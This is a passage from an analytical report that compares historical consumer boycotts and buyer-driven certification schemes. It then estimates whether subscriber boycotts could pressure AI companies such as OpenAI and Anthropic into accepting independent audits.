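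The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, did hurt its target. EconEdLink's *Historic Boycotts* names the Women's Political Council as the boycott's first sponsor, followed by the Montgomery Improvement Association, which Martin Luther King led. Black residents, who made up about three quarters of the passengers, stayed off the buses for 381 days from December 1955. They walked or rode in a car pool that the association organised.

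In April 1956, under pressure from the boycott, Montgomery's bus company told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation. The city obtained a state court order requiring them to continue, so the company could not concede even though it was willing to. Segregation on the buses ended because Black women from Montgomery had sued in federal court and the Supreme Court upheld their victory that November. On the day of that ruling, a local judge banned the boycotters' car pool. Without the ruling, the boycott might have been close to collapse.

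California's grape boycott grew out of a strike that farm workers around Delano began in September 1965. The growers hired replacements, and the union then asked shoppers to stop buying the growers' products. Schenley, a liquor company that also grew grapes, had well-known brands to protect and recognised the union in 1966. Table grape growers held out until July 1970.

American law forbids most unions to organise boycotts of shops that sell a disputed product, but the farm workers could do so because the statute excluded them. They picketed supermarkets across the country, and dockworkers in Britain refused to unload Californian grapes. Meanwhile, the US Defense Department bought more grapes for its troops. When the union's contracts expired in 1973, many growers signed with a rival union, and the boycott began again. Farm workers got a legal right to union elections only when California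 passed a law in 1975.

A more recent labour campaign also relied on allies. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, reports that Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over the closure of a factory in Honduras. Students had persuaded dozens of universities to end their clothing contracts with the company, each worth many individual purchases. The company then reopened the plant.

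### Cancelling an app or avoiding a car

A boycott of streaming services is a closer precedent for chatbot subscriptions than a boycott of grapes. In September 2025 ABC, a television network owned by Disney, suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The head of the federal broadcasting regulator had threatened action hours earlier. Viewers cancelled Disney's streaming services, Disney+ and Hulu, in response. Antenna, a firm that tracks subscriptions, estimated that 8% of Disney+'s American subscribers cancelled that month, up from 4% in August. Hulu's rate rose from 5% to 10%.

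Kimmel was back on the air within a week. The cancellations may have helped, but actors, writers, unions and some Republican senators had also objected, and Disney would have seen only a few days of cancellation data before deciding to bring him back. Disney announced higher prices on the day he returned, and the increase probably caused some of the month's cancellations.

The damage to Disney+ was hard to find in the company's accounts. Disney reported 131.6 million subscribers worldwide at the end of September, 3.8 million more than three months earlier. Cancelled subscriptions usually run until the end of the paid period, so this total probably still included some people who had cancelled. Disney then stopped publishing subscriber numbers, as it had announced in August, so outsiders could only estimate whether the boycotters had come back.

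Uber faced a similar revolt in January 2017, when users accused it of undermining a taxi strike against President Trump's travel ban. Uber later told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using its app within days. Li and colleagues recount that the company apologised and set aside money for drivers affected by the ban, but they call this success an outlier among online boycotts started by individuals. It helped that a rival, Lyft, offered almost the same service through an app that took a minute to install.

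People replace their cars far less often, so a boycott of a carmaker develops slowly. Many liberals, who had been Tesla's natural customers, turned against the company as its chief executive, Elon Musk, became a prominent supporter of Trump. Four Yale economists, Kenneth Gillingham, Matthew Kotchen, James Levinsohn and Barry Nalebuff, used county registration records to estimate that Tesla's American sales between October 2022 and April 2025 would have been 67% to 83% higher without Musk's partisanship, a difference of at least a million cars. Rival makers sold more electric cars as a result.

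The estimate depends on what Tesla would have sold if Musk had stayed out of politics, which nobody can observe. It also includes people who came to dislike the brand but didn't join the organised protests of 2025. Tesla's worldwide deliveries in the first quarter of 2025 were 13% lower than a year earlier, but the company was also changing its production lines for its most popular model and facing strong Chinese competition.

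Musk said in April 2025 that he would spend less time on his government work, and he left at the end of May. The boycott may have contributed, though his appointment was temporary anyway. Tesla's deliveries still fell about 9% in 2025. Its share price, which had roughly halved by the spring, ended the year higher than it started because investors were betting on robots and self-driving taxis. Customers have less influence over a company when its investors care more about products it has not yet sold.

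### Which conditions mattered?

The table compares seven of these cases on two of the conditions from the theory of boycotts: whether customers could easily do without the product, and whether the target could give the boycotters what they wanted.

| Boycott | Could customers easily do without? | Could the target meet the demand? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montgomery buses, 1955–56 | No, they walked or shared cars | No, the city enforced segregation | A court ended segregation |
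| French wine, 2003 | Yes | No, it concerned foreign policy | No change in policy |
| Cottage cheese, 2011 | Yes, for a while | Yes | Lasting price cut |
| Goya, 2020 | Yes, but regular customers stayed | Partly, by apologising | No concession |
| Bud Light, 2023 | Yes | No agreed demand | Lasting loss of sales |
| Disney+, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Show restored within a week |
| Tesla, 2025 | Yes, when buying a new car | Only through Musk | Musk left government |

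Boycotts did more damage when customers could easily switch to substitutes, as the theory predicts, but substitutes alone were not enough. Goya's customers could have bought other beans but did not want to. In Montgomery, people had no good alternative to the buses and still held out for more than a year, because they had an organisation, a car pool and a grievance that affected them every day. The boycotters also need to be the company's own customers, which is easy to overlook when a campaign is popular online.

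A clear demand that the target could meet seems to have mattered more for winning a concession than lasting damage to sales. The dairies could cut a price and Disney could put a programme back on the air, and everyone could see whether they had. Bud Light's boycotters did much more lasting damage to sales than Disney's but won much less. Seven famous cases cannot prove this, especially as people remember boycotts that ended dramatically.

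The evidence on media attention is stronger because it comes from larger samples. King found that boycotts run by large organisations got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those run by informal groups, and that celebrity support almost quadrupled it. Highly regarded companies also attracted more coverage, so he advises them to concede early. Yet the boycotts of Disney+ and Uber spread without a large organisation running them, so a formal group may matter less when customers can cancel on their phones.

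Consumers' attention is also limited, which is another reason to target one company at a time. *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (UT News, 2017) argues that each new boycott makes the others less likely to succeed, and notes that one anti-Trump campaign launched boycotts of more than 50 companies in about 200 days.

The Bud Light boycott had lasting effects because customers formed new habits, and the boycott of Israel's dairies did because the dairies had reason to fear that their customers or the government would act again. Of these, only the fear of further action gives a company a reason to keep its promise.

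The quick victories also came when boycotters wanted a company to undo something, such as a price rise, a suspension or an offensive advertisement. Annual independent audits would require an AI company to start something new and keep doing it after the public has lost interest. The grape boycott is the closest parallel among these cases. It took five years to win contracts that lasted three years, after which the workers needed a law.

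## When has buyer pressure led to independent certification?

Some campaigns led to inspections that continued after the public lost interest. In most of these cases, campaigners embarrassed a well-known company that bought from obscure suppliers, and the company then refused to buy from any that failed an inspection. Shoppers seldom paid much more for the inspected products.

### The White Label

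The National Consumers' League, formed in 1899 from four local American groups, asked shoppers to buy from decent employers. Its New York group already published a White List of shops that met its standards for pay, hours and holidays. Florence Kelley, the League's secretary, writes in *The Consumers' League* that the list grew from eight shops to forty. When the League dropped a shop, members moved their accounts elsewhere and told the owner why, and according to Kelley no shop was willing to stay off the list for long. She admits that some of the largest stores never joined, because their customers didn't care.

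The League next turned to the factories that supplied the shops, beginning with makers of women's white muslin underwear. To sew the League's White Label into its goods, a manufacturer had to sign a contract agreeing to do all the work on its own premises, employ nobody under sixteen, limit work to ten hours a day and sixty hours a week, and obey the state's factory law. The ban on sending work out to people's homes also appealed to customers' self-interest, since many feared catching diseases from clothes sewn in crowded tenements.

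The League both wrote the standard and inspected the factories. According to *Textile Labor Conditions And Efforts To Improve Them*, an early textbook, it examined each factory before granting the label and continued to inspect it afterwards. Kelley counted eighteen approved factories in six states. They were probably already among the better employers, so the number does not show how many workers' conditions improved. The contract also set no minimum wage.

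The League gave up the label in 1918. By then trade unions were promoting their own labels, and the League was putting more of its effort into laws, which applied to factories whose customers had never heard of the League. In 1908 it had helped Oregon persuade the Supreme Court to uphold a ten-hour limit on women's working days.

### Nestlé appoints a commission

In July 1977 campaigners in Minnesota called a boycott of Nestlé, the Swiss food company, over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries. They argued that the marketing persuaded mothers to give up breastfeeding for a product that many could not afford or prepare safely. Some families diluted the powder to make it last, and others had only dirty water to mix it with.

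The campaigners also lobbied for a standard. In 1981 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code that restricted formula advertising and free samples, with only the United States voting against it. McGraw Hill's textbook case *Nestlé* reports that only 25 of the WHO's 157 member countries had written national versions by the end of 1983.

In 1982, Nestlé instructed its staff to follow the code. It also set up a commission of clergy and scientists, chaired by the former American secretary of state Edmund Muskie, to audit their compliance. The commission recommended changes to the instructions, which Nestlé made that October. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, then settled several disputes over the code's meaning, sometimes by rejecting both sides' interpretations. The campaigners suspended the boycott in January 1984 and formally ended it that autumn.

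Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, credit the commission with helping to settle the dispute. Muskie chaired the commission and so was not a neutral judge, but it had given the campaigners somewhere to send complaints and had changed what Nestlé told its sales staff. The campaigners still did not rely on it. They developed and paid for their own monitoring programme after the settlement, according to *Action for Corporate Accountability*, the Minnesota Historical Society's inventory of the campaign's papers.

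In 1988 some of the campaigners called for a new boycott, saying that Nestlé was giving hospitals free formula to win customers. Muskie's commission investigated and cleared the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nestle's Not 'Dumping' Formula, Panel Finds*, it concluded that the 1984 agreement did not require Nestlé to stop free supplies, and that a later international resolution against such supplies applied only to governments. The campaigners thought the resolution merely clarified what Nestlé had already agreed to. Much of this argument was about what the rule meant, which inspecting hospitals could not have settled.

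Nestlé had stopped advertising formula to consumers and giving samples directly to mothers by 1978, before the code or the commission existed. But in 1997, a coalition that monitored formula marketing accused the company of systematically violating the code.

### Dolphin-safe tuna

Large yellowfin tuna often swim with dolphins in the eastern Pacific, so fishing crews caught the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. American boats killed more than 100,000 dolphins a year on average between 1960 and 1972. Congress then began to limit the killing, and by 1990 foreign boats caused most of the deaths.

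Environmentalists had called for boycotts of canned tuna since the early 1970s with little success. In 1988 they released film that a biologist, Samuel LaBudde, had secretly shot of dolphins dying in tuna nets. The Los Angeles Times' *Film Turns Tide for Dolphins at StarKist Tuna* (1990) reports that managers at Heinz, which owned the largest canner, StarKist, had been following complaints through focus groups and phone calls but worried about where else they would get fish. In December 1989 a record-company chairman, Jerry Moss, had lunch with Heinz's chief executive and argued that the company could solve the problem in one move.

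StarKist announced in April 1990 that it would no longer sell tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins, and its two main rivals did the same within hours. The three companies had 84% of the American market, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, so fishing fleets that wanted to sell there had little choice but to comply. Most American boats moved to the western Pacific, where tuna and dolphins do not swim together.

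The government supplied the standard and the inspectors. Congress defined "dolphin-safe" later that year. The law already required American boats to carry observers, who recorded whether crews had surrounded or killed dolphins. Without these observers, the canners would have had to rely on the captains' own reports.

People soon disagreed about the definition. The Los Angeles Times' *'Dolphin-Safe' Claims Remain Cause for Debate* reports that the campaign group Earth Island Institute accused the canner Bumble Bee of selling fish caught by methods that killed dolphins, while Bumble Bee insisted that its tuna met the definition. In 1997 Congress voted to let boats surround dolphins as long as none died, partly to satisfy Mexico and other exporting countries. The big canners promised to keep to the stricter rule, and federal courts later blocked the looser one.

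Dolphin deaths fell to fewer than 5,000 a year in the 1990s. *25th Anniversary of Dolphin Safe Tuna* (Phillips, 2015), an Earth Island Institute article, gives an official count of 880 for 2012. It is hard to say how much of this decline the label caused. Deaths had fallen substantially before it existed. In the same few years, the United States also banned imports from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins, then signed an agreement with those countries that set quotas and put observers on their boats.

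The dolphin-safe label also spread to places where it meant very little. The Conversation's *Dolphin friendly tuna* points out that almost all canned tuna in Britain is skipjack, a species that was never part of the dolphin problem. A British shopper could buy a dolphin-safe tin without helping any dolphins, and the label didn't show whether the tuna were being overfished.

### Home Depot and the forests

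After boycotts of tropical timber in the early 1990s, companies began to make environmental claims that customers could not check. In *Certified Globalization*, the sociologist Tim Bartley (2004) recounts that the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was developed as an alternative to boycotts and a way to test such claims. The World Wildlife Fund made certification a core project only after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Rio summit. Austria withdrew a law restricting tropical timber imports when other countries challenged it as a trade barrier, then gave about $1.2 million from the abandoned programme to the FSC.

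Bartley's *Certifying Forests and Factories* (2003) makes it hard to credit buyers alone with the rise of certification. It attributes both forest certification and the inspection of clothing factories, which took a similar form at about the same time, to campaigns against companies and to a political climate that favoured free trade and private solutions. Governments that thought they could not regulate imports helped pay for these private schemes instead.

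The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began work in 1993. Its members vote in three chambers, which represent economic, social and environmental interests, and it accredits independent firms to inspect forests against its standard. It also tracks wood from the forest to the shop. At first, mostly smaller landowners joined.

Large producers had more reason to join once their customers asked for it. The Rainforest Action Network organised protests at Home Depot's stores for more than a year, and in May 1999 a shareholder resolution against selling old-growth wood won 11% of the vote. That August the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and to prefer certified wood. BuildingGreen, a trade publication, estimated that Home Depot sold close to 10% of the world's lumber at the time.

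Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) describes the policy's results after five years. Home Depot had cut its purchases from Indonesia by more than 85% and could trace the wood in everything it sold, including brooms and hammers. It had also brokered talks in which Chilean companies agreed to stop logging native forests. Trillium had helped file the shareholder resolution, so it had some reason to advertise a victory, but it also reports that short supply and "very limited consumer demand" had slowed Home Depot's move to certified wood.

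Home Depot's promise did not name the FSC, so the campaign won a large change in purchasing without securing the wording that would have made it permanent. In 2011 forty of the company's stores around San Francisco began to sell only FSC-certified framing lumber, at no extra charge, according to National Wildlife Federation's *Bay Area Home Depot Stores Stock Up on Sustainable Wood* (2011). But in 2022 the American environmental group NRDC complained in *Home Depot* that the company had no commitment to FSC certification and still had not defined an "endangered" forest.

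### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked two of its factories against a code of conduct used by European retailers, but had not examined whether the building was safe.

Before the collapse, unions and labour groups had drafted a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh. It needed four companies to take effect, but only the German retailer Tchibo and the American owner of Calvin Klein had signed. After the collapse, more than a million people signed petitions urging the brands to join. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed within three weeks, and dozens of others followed within days. Labour groups mostly avoided calling for a boycott of Bangladeshi clothes, which could have left the workers without jobs.

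The companies and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord hired its own engineers, published their reports and required companies to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The companies also had to make sure factories could afford the repairs. If a company broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case.

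More than 200 companies eventually signed. Engineers inspected over 1,600 factories, which by 2019 had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. In 2020 a Bangladeshi organisation run jointly by brands, unions and factory owners took over the work. Critics feared that the owners would weaken the inspections, but they have continued for many years after the public anger faded.

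The Accord is the clearest case of pressure on brands quickly leading to real inspections. But it followed an undeniable disaster, and the unions had already drafted an agreement.

### Where rival labels come from

| Campaign | Who gave way | Who wrote the standard | Who inspected | Competing standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White Label | Underwear makers | The League | The League | Union labels |
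| Infant formula | Nestlé | WHO | Nestlé's commission and the campaigners | Nestlé's reading of the code |
| Tuna | StarKist, then its rivals | Congress | Observers on boats | A looser definition in 1997 |
| Forests | Home Depot | FSC | Firms accredited by the FSC | An industry label |
| Bangladesh | H&M and other brands | Unions and brands | The Accord's engineers | A rival group of brands |

Companies that dislike a demanding standard can write an easier one. The American forest industry launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994, a year after the FSC began. Schulz (2013), in *New Governance and Industry Culture*, reports that critics called the SFI's first standard vague, and that the standard made no commitments on workers' safety or indigenous people's rights. In Bangladesh, Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker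 Safety instead of joining the Accord. The Alliance also paid for inspections and published the results, but it gave unions no power to enforce its members' promises.

An industry can create a label before campaigners demand one. Schulz traces American forest certification to 1941, when timber companies founded the American Tree Farm System. The US Forest Service was then proposing either public ownership of forests or national regulation of logging, and the companies wanted neither. A programme run by a "publicity man" gave certificates to about 400 landowners in Alabama and Arkansas with little or no inspection of their land. The system adopted independent audits about fifty years later.

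The SFI improved much faster because it competed with the FSC and some of its customers could tell the two labels apart. It began to promote outside audits in 1998, later gave people from outside the industry seats on its board, and added rules on safety and indigenous rights. Trillium attributes part of this to pressure from Home Depot, which continued to prefer the FSC although large forest companies wanted it to treat the labels equally.

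Ordinary shoppers could not have applied this pressure. Trellis' *Who's Peddling Pulp Fiction in the SFI vs. FSC Forestry Wars?* suggests that only the most dedicated green consumer could be expected to understand how the labels differed. Home Depot could afford to investigate, and it and the two certification programmes helped pay for Meridian Institute's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative*. The study concluded that the industry's label might not cover the full range of environmental and social concerns.

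A weaker label does the most harm when the main buyers accept either it or a stricter one. Producers then have no reason to pay for the stricter inspection, and those already paying for it may stop. If one large buyer insists on the stricter label, the organization that runs the weaker one has to raise its standard or lose that buyer's business.

### Do shoppers pay for ethical labels?

Most people say they would pay more for ethical goods. In a 1999 poll, 76% of Americans said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, more than half said they would pay at least a dollar extra per pound for Fair Trade coffee, whose growers receive a guaranteed minimum price. But respondents did not have to spend the money, and some will have wanted to sound generous.

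Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, studied real purchases in 26 American grocery stores in 2008 and 2009. They put a Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees in half the stores. The bins in the other stores got a label of the same size and colour that gave only the brand name. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. The Fair Trade label increased sales of the two coffees by about 10% with no change in price, or roughly $30 a week for an average store.

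The researchers then tested prices. Both coffees carried a Fair Trade label throughout, but for four weeks each store charged an extra dollar a pound and displayed a sign linking the higher price to Fair Trade. Customers of the more expensive coffee, normally $11.99, kept buying it. Sales of the cheaper one, normally $10.99, fell by 30%, and many of its customers seem to have switched to the only other coffee priced at $10.99.

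To interpret this, the researchers needed to know how customers react to prices when Fair Trade isn't mentioned. Ordinary sales promotions suggested that the stores' coffees had an elasticity (the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price) of about −4. At that elasticity, an 8% price increase would have cut sales of the more expensive coffee by about a third, so the label seems to have prevented a large loss. The estimated change in sales with the label is imprecise, however, and is compatible with anything from a 13% fall to an 18% rise.

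For the cheaper coffee, the Fair Trade label seems to have made almost no difference to how customers reacted to the price increase. The coffee kept about 70% of its sales, but it would probably have kept nearly as much without the label. People who keep buying a certified product after its price rises may therefore be doing so because they like the product, not because it is certified.

Surveys can still show which causes people care about most. In *Fast Fashion or Clean Clothes?*, Ravi and Teitelbaum asked 2,014 Americans to choose between garments with different prices and labels. Support for most labels fell as prices rose, but it fell much less for clothes made without child labour. Bad news about a company breaking unions or underpaying workers also affected people's choices more than good news on the same subjects. If real shoppers behave similarly, a company would lose more from having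 poor labour practices exposed than it would gain from a certificate.

The effect of a label may also take years to appear. Two early studies of the dolphin-safe tuna label used about 30 months of data from after its introduction and found no effect on demand. *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) used 66 months of data and found that the label increased canned tuna's market share compared with similar canned foods. The paper suggests that shoppers needed time to notice the label and believe it.

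This fits what happened at Home Depot. Certification spread when a retailer or manufacturer absorbed the cost, or when the added cost was small enough for customers to ignore. It would have spread much more slowly if it had depended on each shopper choosing to pay extra.

### Did certification change what it certified?

A label's growth is easier to measure than its effect, because the most responsible producers usually join first. If certified forests are in better condition than others, they may have been so before certification. The better studies therefore compare certified producers with similar uncertified ones and follow both over time.

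Such studies of the FSC disagree. Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak estimated in 2015 that certification reduced deforestation by about five percentage points in part of Indonesia between 2000 and 2008, and that nearby villages had less air pollution. But in 2018, Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter found that certification had no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico. One explanation may be that certification mostly changes how people log, for example by protecting streams, and much deforestation has other causes, such as farming.

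The effects of certification also depend on local conditions. Bartley studied certified forests and factories in Indonesia and concluded that one cannot predict a certificate's effects from the wording of its standard, according to Governance Across Borders' *The importance of being implemented* (2010). For instance, a rule about indigenous land rights is hard to apply where the government does not recognise those rights.

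The evidence on factory safety is more encouraging. The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised experiment with the Alliance in 84 factories in Bangladesh. In some, the Western buyers enforced a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. These factories complied with the law more fully and became slightly safer, with no sign that wages or employment fell. The improvements were larger in factories that were already well managed.

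Certification can also fail to help some of the people buyers had in mind. Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn studied Fair Trade coffee growers in Costa Rica and found that certification raised prices and incomes for farm owners, but not the wages of the unskilled workers they hired.

Certification seems to work best when inspectors look for specific faults that a producer can fix, and when buyers will leave if the producer doesn't fix them. It therefore seems better suited to problems like missing fire doors than to protecting a forest over the long term.

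### Who could be AI's Home Depot?

A few companies dominate the AI industry, as they did the tuna industry in 1990, so a concession by one would put immediate pressure on the rest. AI companies also have well-known brands to protect, and their customers cannot see the conduct that campaigners object to.

StarKist and Home Depot could switch suppliers without changing much about their own operations, because StarKist bought its fish from boats owned by others and Home Depot could buy its lumber from another sawmill. OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves the producers, so if they accept an audit, they have to pay for it, open their own files and fix whatever the auditor finds. Most subscribers also buy directly from the developer, so there is no retailer that could refuse to sell an uncertified model.

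Some companies partly occupy that position. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell businesses access to other developers' models through their cloud services, and Apple and Google decide which apps people can easily install on their phones. Any of them could require a certificate. But Google has its own models to sell, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Home Depot, by contrast, did not own a large share of the sawmills it bought from, and it had many more suppliers to choose from than a company that wants one of the best AI models.

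The closest precedent without an independent buyer between producer and consumer is Nestlé, which made infant formula, sold it under its own name and appointed the people who checked its conduct. Campaigners against Nestlé had two advantages that AI campaigners mostly lack. An international body had written down what the company should do, and volunteers could check much of it by visiting a maternity ward and looking for free samples, whereas a visit to a data centre wouldn't show whether a developer had tested its model properly.

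AI campaigners could more easily copy the unions in Bangladesh, which wrote their agreement before the brands had much reason to sign it. For a few weeks after the Rana Plaza factory collapse, companies would agree to almost anything reasonable. If the unions had spent those weeks arguing about what an inspector should look for, H&M could have announced its own inspection programme.

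## What would AI companies lose if consumers left?

If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, an AI company would lose $240 million a year, which is about half a percent of OpenAI's revenue. Only a very large boycott could cause that many cancellations, although the organisers of the 2026 ChatGPT boycott claimed more than a million participants. Most chatbot users pay nothing, so losing them would cost a company much less.

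### Who pays, and for how long?

The best evidence on paying customers comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI (which makes Grok). 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all paying consumers were on basic plans that cost $30 a month or less. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and people with incomes above $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those with incomes below $50,000.

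Most paying customers leave an AI company within a year. IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Harvard study, reports that four AI companies kept between 20% and 45% of their paying customers after a year, while Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70%. OpenAI kept 77% of new payers after one month and about 45% after a year, the highest rate of the four. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, switching to that company rose by about 25% that month and was still 23% higher the month after.

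Egan and colleagues also built a model of how people choose between services. It allows the value of having two services to differ from the sum of their separate values:

value of both = value of A + value of B + Γ

If Γ (gamma) is negative, the services are substitutes. Suppose ChatGPT is worth $30 a month to someone, Claude is worth $28, and having both is worth $40. Γ is then −$18. At $20 each, this person buys ChatGPT and gains $10. They would not add Claude, because it would bring only another $10 of value. If they boycott ChatGPT and buy Claude instead, they gain $8, so the boycott costs them $2 a month.

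People who pay for both services may do so because the services complement each other or because they like AI in general. The researchers followed the same people over time to separate these explanations, and found that general enthusiasm for AI mattered much more than loyalty to one company. People also increasingly treated the services as substitutes. IT之家 reports an estimated price elasticity of −4.6, so a company that raised its price by 10% would lose about 46% of its paying customers.

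People who would leave over $2 a month may switch even if they don't feel strongly about audits, which helps boycott organisers. But they may also come back for a small discount, whether or not the company has hired an auditor.

Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the study's main estimates use only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which reduced the sample to 82 million people. Card records leave out free users and corporate accounts, and they do not show why anyone cancelled. Someone who starts paying in another way may look like a lost customer. The elasticity also depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the count of who paid. Two of the researchers advise Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, and one of them is also a paid consultant to it. That researcher says Fiserv did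 not direct the work.

### Are subscriptions getting "stickier"?

The American bank PNC seems to have found the opposite. Its *Consumer Health Check April 2026* (2026) reports that subscriptions are "getting stickier". Among the 2% of its households that paid for AI, the average unbroken run of monthly payments rose from 4.9 months in March 2024 to 6.7 months in March 2026. PNC's *Consumer Health Check February 2026* (2026) put the average at 7.5 months, so the exact figure seems to depend on the method.

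Both findings can be true because PNC counts payments to any AI company, while Egan and colleagues measure retention among customers of one company. Suppose 100 households start paying for ChatGPT in January. A year later, 45 still do, 25 have moved to Claude without missing a month, and 30 have stopped paying for AI. OpenAI has kept 45% of the households, but 70% have paid for AI without a break. People could be getting more attached to AI while remaining ready to leave any particular company.

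Established customers are also more likely to keep paying than new ones. According to the data firm YipitData, 80.4% of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 were still paying for ChatGPT six months later, compared with 72.5% of those who had been paying for both. Many of these customers had already stayed past their first month, when OpenAI loses almost a quarter of new payers.

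Part of PNC's increase may reflect the age of the market. Few people paid for a chatbot before 2023, so hardly anyone could have had a run much longer than a year by March 2024. By March 2026 a run could have lasted three years, so the average could have risen even if people cancelled as readily as before.

### What would a million cancellations cost?

OpenAI depends on consumers more than Anthropic does, but less than it used to. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026, compared with about 20% for Anthropic. By the third quarter of 2026, consumers and businesses each accounted for about half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026), which relays an interview with the company's finance chief.

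Both companies have also grown very fast. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and $16.96 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
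| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue at a yearly rate | $50bn | $68bn |
| Estimated share from consumers | About 50% | About 20% |
| $240m as a share of all revenue | 0.48% | 0.35% |
| $240m as a share of consumer revenue | 0.96% | 1.8% |

These comparisons are rough. Anthropic's total includes what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas for some partners' sales OpenAI records only the portion it receives. The 20% estimate for Anthropic also predates the company's growth over the summer, and its consumer share may have fallen since.

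OpenAI could replace a million lost subscribers quickly. According to 孙, it gained about 22 million paying users in the third quarter, or roughly a million every four days. A boycott concentrated in the United States would be more noticeable. If 2.4% of some 270 million American adults paid for ChatGPT in April, it had about 6.5 million American subscribers, and a million cancellations would have removed nearly one in six.

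AI companies would lose more if the people leaving were on expensive plans. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that households paying for AI spent a median of $20 a month, while 7% spent more than $100. One $100 subscriber brings in as much revenue as five $20 subscribers, though heavy users usually cost more to serve.

But $240 million overstates the damage, because some of the million subscribers would have left anyway. If they would otherwise have cancelled at YipitData's six-month rate for a full year, the boycott would cost OpenAI about $195 million in revenue. The company would also save whatever it spent on serving them. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter doesn't show whether it makes money on a typical subscriber, because the company spends heavily on other things, including research.

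### Is that enough to pay for an audit?

A thorough audit of a leading AI developer has no established price. Suppose the fees and staff time cost $10 million a year, five times the amount assumed for Larkspur, the invented chatbot company used earlier. If the developer makes $12 a month on each subscriber, as Larkspur does, about 70,000 people staying away for a year would cost it as much as the audit.

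Delaying a launch could cost a company far more than paying the auditor. Customers switch when a rival releases a better model, so a company that waits a month for an auditor's approval may lose some of them. If the delay cost OpenAI $200 million, less than 5% of one month's revenue, the boycott would need almost 1.5 million people instead of 70,000. Campaigners could make their demand much cheaper for the company to meet by asking for audits that do not hold up launches. That check would be weaker, though, because the auditor might find a dangerous fault after the public had started using the model.

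A small loss of revenue may lead investors to lower an AI company's valuation by a much larger amount. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its yearly revenue. At that ratio, a permanent loss of $240 million in yearly revenue would reduce the company's value by $6 billion. This calculation is crude, and investors might dismiss the loss as temporary.

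Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was still running at about $50 billion a year through November, nearly 20% below its internal target. Managers under pressure to close a gap of about $12 billion may worry about any bad news, but they may also be less willing to delay a launch.

### Why free users are different

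About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, most of them for free. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses some advertising revenue but saves the cost of answering that person's questions. According to 孙, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August. Even if all of this came from the roughly 1.1 billion people who do not pay, each would bring in about 90 cents a year. Losing a million of them would cost OpenAI about $900,000 a year in advertising revenue.

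That figure could rise a lot, since the advertising business was less than 200 days old. Free users might also become subscribers. If 2% of the million would have bought a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would lose another $4.8 million a year, more than five times the advertising loss.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models the choice a company faces between earning money from free users now and investing in turning them into subscribers. In the model, when competition gets stronger and people are readier to leave, the company does best by shifting from answers that earn advertising money to free answers that may lead to a subscription. If free users threatened to leave over secrecy, a company might therefore respond by making the free product more pleasant.

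User numbers have helped AI companies persuade investors that they will eventually make money. But Neely reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December that revenue was now the company's main goal, and that it would sometimes build new capabilities for customers who can pay before offering them to everyone. The free tier would remain. Losing free users would probably embarrass OpenAI less now than when it judged itself by its weekly users.

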